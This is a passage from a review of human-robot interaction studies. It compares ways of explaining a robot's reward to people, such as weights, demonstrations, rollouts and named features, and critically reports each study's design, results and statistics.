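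Sanneman's thesis covers a longer series of experiments, which varied the number of features, the number of tasks a person had to do at once, and the number of agents sharing the work. The results suggest a trade-off in which direct and complete information about the reward increases workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the domain, the context and the user. People also rated scenarios with more agents more positively. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones. If so, the complexity of the behaviour may matter to people as well as the complexity of the reward.

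The three variables don't include the interpretability of the features or the size of the environment. The 2021 paper predicted that explanations based on behaviour would work best when features were obscure or environments large, so these experiments leave that half of the prediction largely untested. The grid world and the waypoints task may have differed in size, but they also differed in other ways. Later work from the same group doesn't test the prediction either, because Sanneman and colleagues compared abstractions only with each other. Studies of reward bars, such as the one by Anderson and colleagues, don't test it because the bars mix features with behaviour.

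### Weights against demonstrations designed to teach

Demonstrations might help even people who already have the reward weights, since they still have to work out the best behaviour. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that this is particularly difficult when a feature is hard to define, such as "aggressiveness" in driving. It also cites earlier evidence that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the weights.

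Lee designed an experiment to compare showing people the reward weights with using his teaching system, which chooses demonstrations, tests the person and returns to whatever they got wrong. One group sees the weights as numbers and a bar chart, another uses the teaching system, and a third gets both. The experiment uses the delivery and skateboard games from his earlier study, each with three weights. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) also examines combining the two approaches.

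This design is fairer to policy-based explanations than a comparison with HIGHLIGHTS, but asking participants for the weights would still favour those who had just read them. Having participants draw routes on new maps is a better test. In the skateboard game, for example, they would have to judge whether the board is close enough, and the remaining journey long enough, to make fetching it worthwhile. Results from the group given both explanations would show whether demonstrations help people who know the weights make that judgement.

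Lee's earlier experiment also suggests treating people's ratings separately from their scores. Although full feedback improved people's routes, the groups did not differ reliably in how well they thought they understood the game (p = 0.41). In the skateboard game, people who received tests and corrections without extra teaching rated the lesson's usability at 2.64 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.21 for people who saw a fixed sequence of demonstrations. Lee suspects that people get frustrated when they learn they have misunderstood something and then get no further help. An explanation that exposes gaps in someone's understanding may therefore get worse ratings than one that leaves them hidden.

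### Sharing a task with the robot

A small pilot study found an advantage for demonstrations. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had people work with a simulated robot to clear toy ducks and Lego bricks from a table. At each step, both partners chose an item simultaneously. If they chose the same one, neither picked it up and the team still received the penalty for that step. The reward for an item depended on who collected it.

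The study had 12 participants in four groups of three. Three groups watched demonstrations of the task, which were easy for one group, medium for another and hard for the third. The fourth group got a score sheet listing the rewards and could consult it while playing. Everyone played four games with different rewards. The group with easy demonstrations came closest to the best possible team score and gave the highest ratings. The group with the score sheet was the least accurate at identifying the team's strategy from a list.

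With three people per group, one quick learner could have changed the order, so this is only a hint. A plausible reason for the order is that people with the score sheet had to work out how to cooperate with the robot, while the demonstrations showed an ideal human partner in the participant's role. Suppose a duck earns 3 points if the person takes it and 5 if the robot does, while a brick earns 2 from the person and 1 from the robot. A person who looks only at their own column takes the duck, leaving the brick for the robot, and the team earns 4. If the person takes the brick, the robot can take the duck and the team earns 7. To choose the brick, someone with the score sheet has to work this out and trust the robot to make the same calculation.

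Both objective measures also tested behaviour. Participants had to play well and recognise the strategy, but they did not have to state the rewards, which would have been easy with the sheet in front of them. The groups with demonstrations may also have differed in more than difficulty. The algorithm needs more demonstrations to convey the reward when scenes contain fewer objects, so a group's results could partly reflect how many demonstrations it saw.

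### Teaching a robot arm

People may also need an explanation to teach a robot. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from an ambiguity in demonstrations. A person who carries a mug past a laptop at a different distance each time may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright.

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose a resident leads the delivery robot on three trips that cross 0, 3 and 1 lawn cells and never pass a person. The variance is 2.33 for lawn cells and 0 for cells next to people. The robot compares each variance with the values that simulated teachers produce when they do or don't attend to that feature. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern and asks about them. However, consistency can be accidental, since zeros recorded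 at dawn, when nobody was out, would look like deliberate avoidance of people.

The learning step allows for uneven attention:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)).

Here θᵢ is the weight of feature i, φᵢ(τ) is the total amount of that feature in demonstration τ, and βᵢ is how closely the teacher attended to it. If βᵢ is 0, the demonstration gives no information about the feature's weight. After the robot asks about the lawn, the method treats the resident's new trips as mainly about the lawn, so it gives that feature a high β and the others a low one. For the earlier trips, it gives the lawn a low β and the other features a high one.

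Merker and colleagues then compared three ways for a robot to ask for a demonstration. Twelve people with moderate experience of robots guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. The researchers told everyone the four aims, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, keep away from electronics, and keep away from people. In one condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first performed a rollout, a movement based on its current reward. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on that.

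Each person tried all three conditions, in one of the six orders. After a practice round, they gave three demonstrations for a robot that had not learned how to handle people, and three for a robot that had not learned how to handle the laptop. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and trained a new reward. They scored it by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the difference in true reward between the best and worst available trajectories.

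| | No guidance | Rollout | Named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Time per demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the named feature led to an improvement, and it did significantly better than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001). But the gain was about 2% of the scale and came mainly from how the robot used the demonstrations.

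In the main comparison, the researchers adjusted β only in the named-feature condition. They argue that this is fair because the robot had directed the person's attention to a particular feature only in that condition. When they trained on the same demonstrations without the adjustment, the change in that condition fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When they applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), though the named-feature condition still tended to do best.

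The adjustment therefore made a difference of 0.038, almost the same as the 0.039 gap between naming a feature and giving no guidance. An engineer could try the same adjustment after a rollout, since the robot's model already identifies the uncertain feature. The person may have demonstrated something else, though, and that risk seems real because people who had watched a rollout often misidentified the problem, while people who had heard the feature's name overwhelmingly reported emphasising it. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of naming the feature on the demonstrations themselves.

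The demonstrations did change, but not always helpfully. People kept the arm about as far from the named object as in the other conditions. In the task about people, for example, the average distance score was 0.418 with the named feature and 0.412 without guidance. But participants differed more from one another, with the standard deviation rising from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with the named feature. Merker and colleagues think that some participants tried to show a safe working distance while others moved the arm as far away as they could. The request named the feature but gave no weight, so participants could interpret it either way.

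A fuller feature-based explanation might have avoided this. If the delivery robot also gave its current lawn weight, the resident could tell that the penalty was too low and show a trip with a longer detour. The experiment didn't test explanations that include weights, so it is weak evidence about them. The robot also always named the right feature in the experiment. In practice, its diagnosis could be wrong, and a confident request about the wrong feature might be worse than no guidance.

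The behaviour-based condition was also limited because its rollout showed a single movement, and the researchers did not select it for how clearly it showed the error, as Huang and colleagues or Lee might have done. Even so, five people preferred this condition and five preferred the named feature. Some of the first group liked having a concrete movement to correct, while people who preferred the named feature liked knowing where to concentrate. Two preferred no guidance, one because it allowed the easiest demonstrations.

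Workload did not differ reliably (p = 0.48). In the main results, average workload was lowest with the named feature, but the appendix describes a trend towards lower workload with rollouts, so neither direction deserves much weight. Merker and colleagues point out that participants had to guide the same arm through the same task the same number of times. An explanation might still save effort by reducing the number of demonstrations needed, but the study fixed that number in advance.

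### Adding a feature's name to a question

In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot showed people two simulated movements and asked which one they preferred. Because every question included behaviour, the study tests whether naming a feature helps people judge what they see. It does not compare naming a feature with showing behaviour.

The experiment varied the robot's initial estimates of the feature weights and whether the robot named the neglected feature before its questions and asked the person to focus on it. In the uninformed version, the robot kept everything it had inferred from earlier demonstrations, including its errors about neglected features. In the informed version, it kept its estimates for well-taught features, discarded those for neglected ones, and assumed that irrelevant ones had weights near zero. Twelve people tried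 all four combinations, answering ten questions for each of two tasks in every condition. As in the arm study, the robot always named the right feature.

Both the informed starting point and the explanation improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and the explanation helped more when the robot also had the informed starting point (p = 0.002). When questions came with an explanation, people found them easier to answer (p = 0.002), understood the questions' purpose better (p = 0.026) and reported lower workload (p = 0.002). They did not reliably feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly.

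As in the arm study, the explanation also changed the robot's learning rule. When the robot named a feature, the rule treated people's answers as based on that feature alone, and otherwise as based equally on every feature. The improvement in the learned reward therefore can't be attributed to people's answers alone. The ratings of ease and workload are better evidence that the explanation itself helped, though the learning rule also affected which questions the robot chose, and some of those questions may have been easier.

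The difference in workload between the two studies probably reflects the task. Choosing between two movements on a screen takes little physical effort, so most of the work is deciding what to look for, and a feature's name helps with that. Guiding an arm takes physical effort regardless of the explanation. Merker and colleagues compared the explanation conditions of the two studies and found average physical demand of 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, but this difference was not significant, and the two groups were different people.

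A drawback of focusing on one feature is that the robot may not learn how to balance it against the others. Suppose the delivery robot asks a resident to compare the pavement with the route past people, and to focus on people. The resident picks the pavement, but would still pick it if the detour were 10 steps longer. From this answer, the robot learns that it should avoid people, but not how many extra steps that is worth. In simulations with one neglected feature, rewards learned with the informed starting point and explanations improved quickly over the first few questions and then got worse, because the robot kept learning about that feature without learning this balance. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features without being told where to look.
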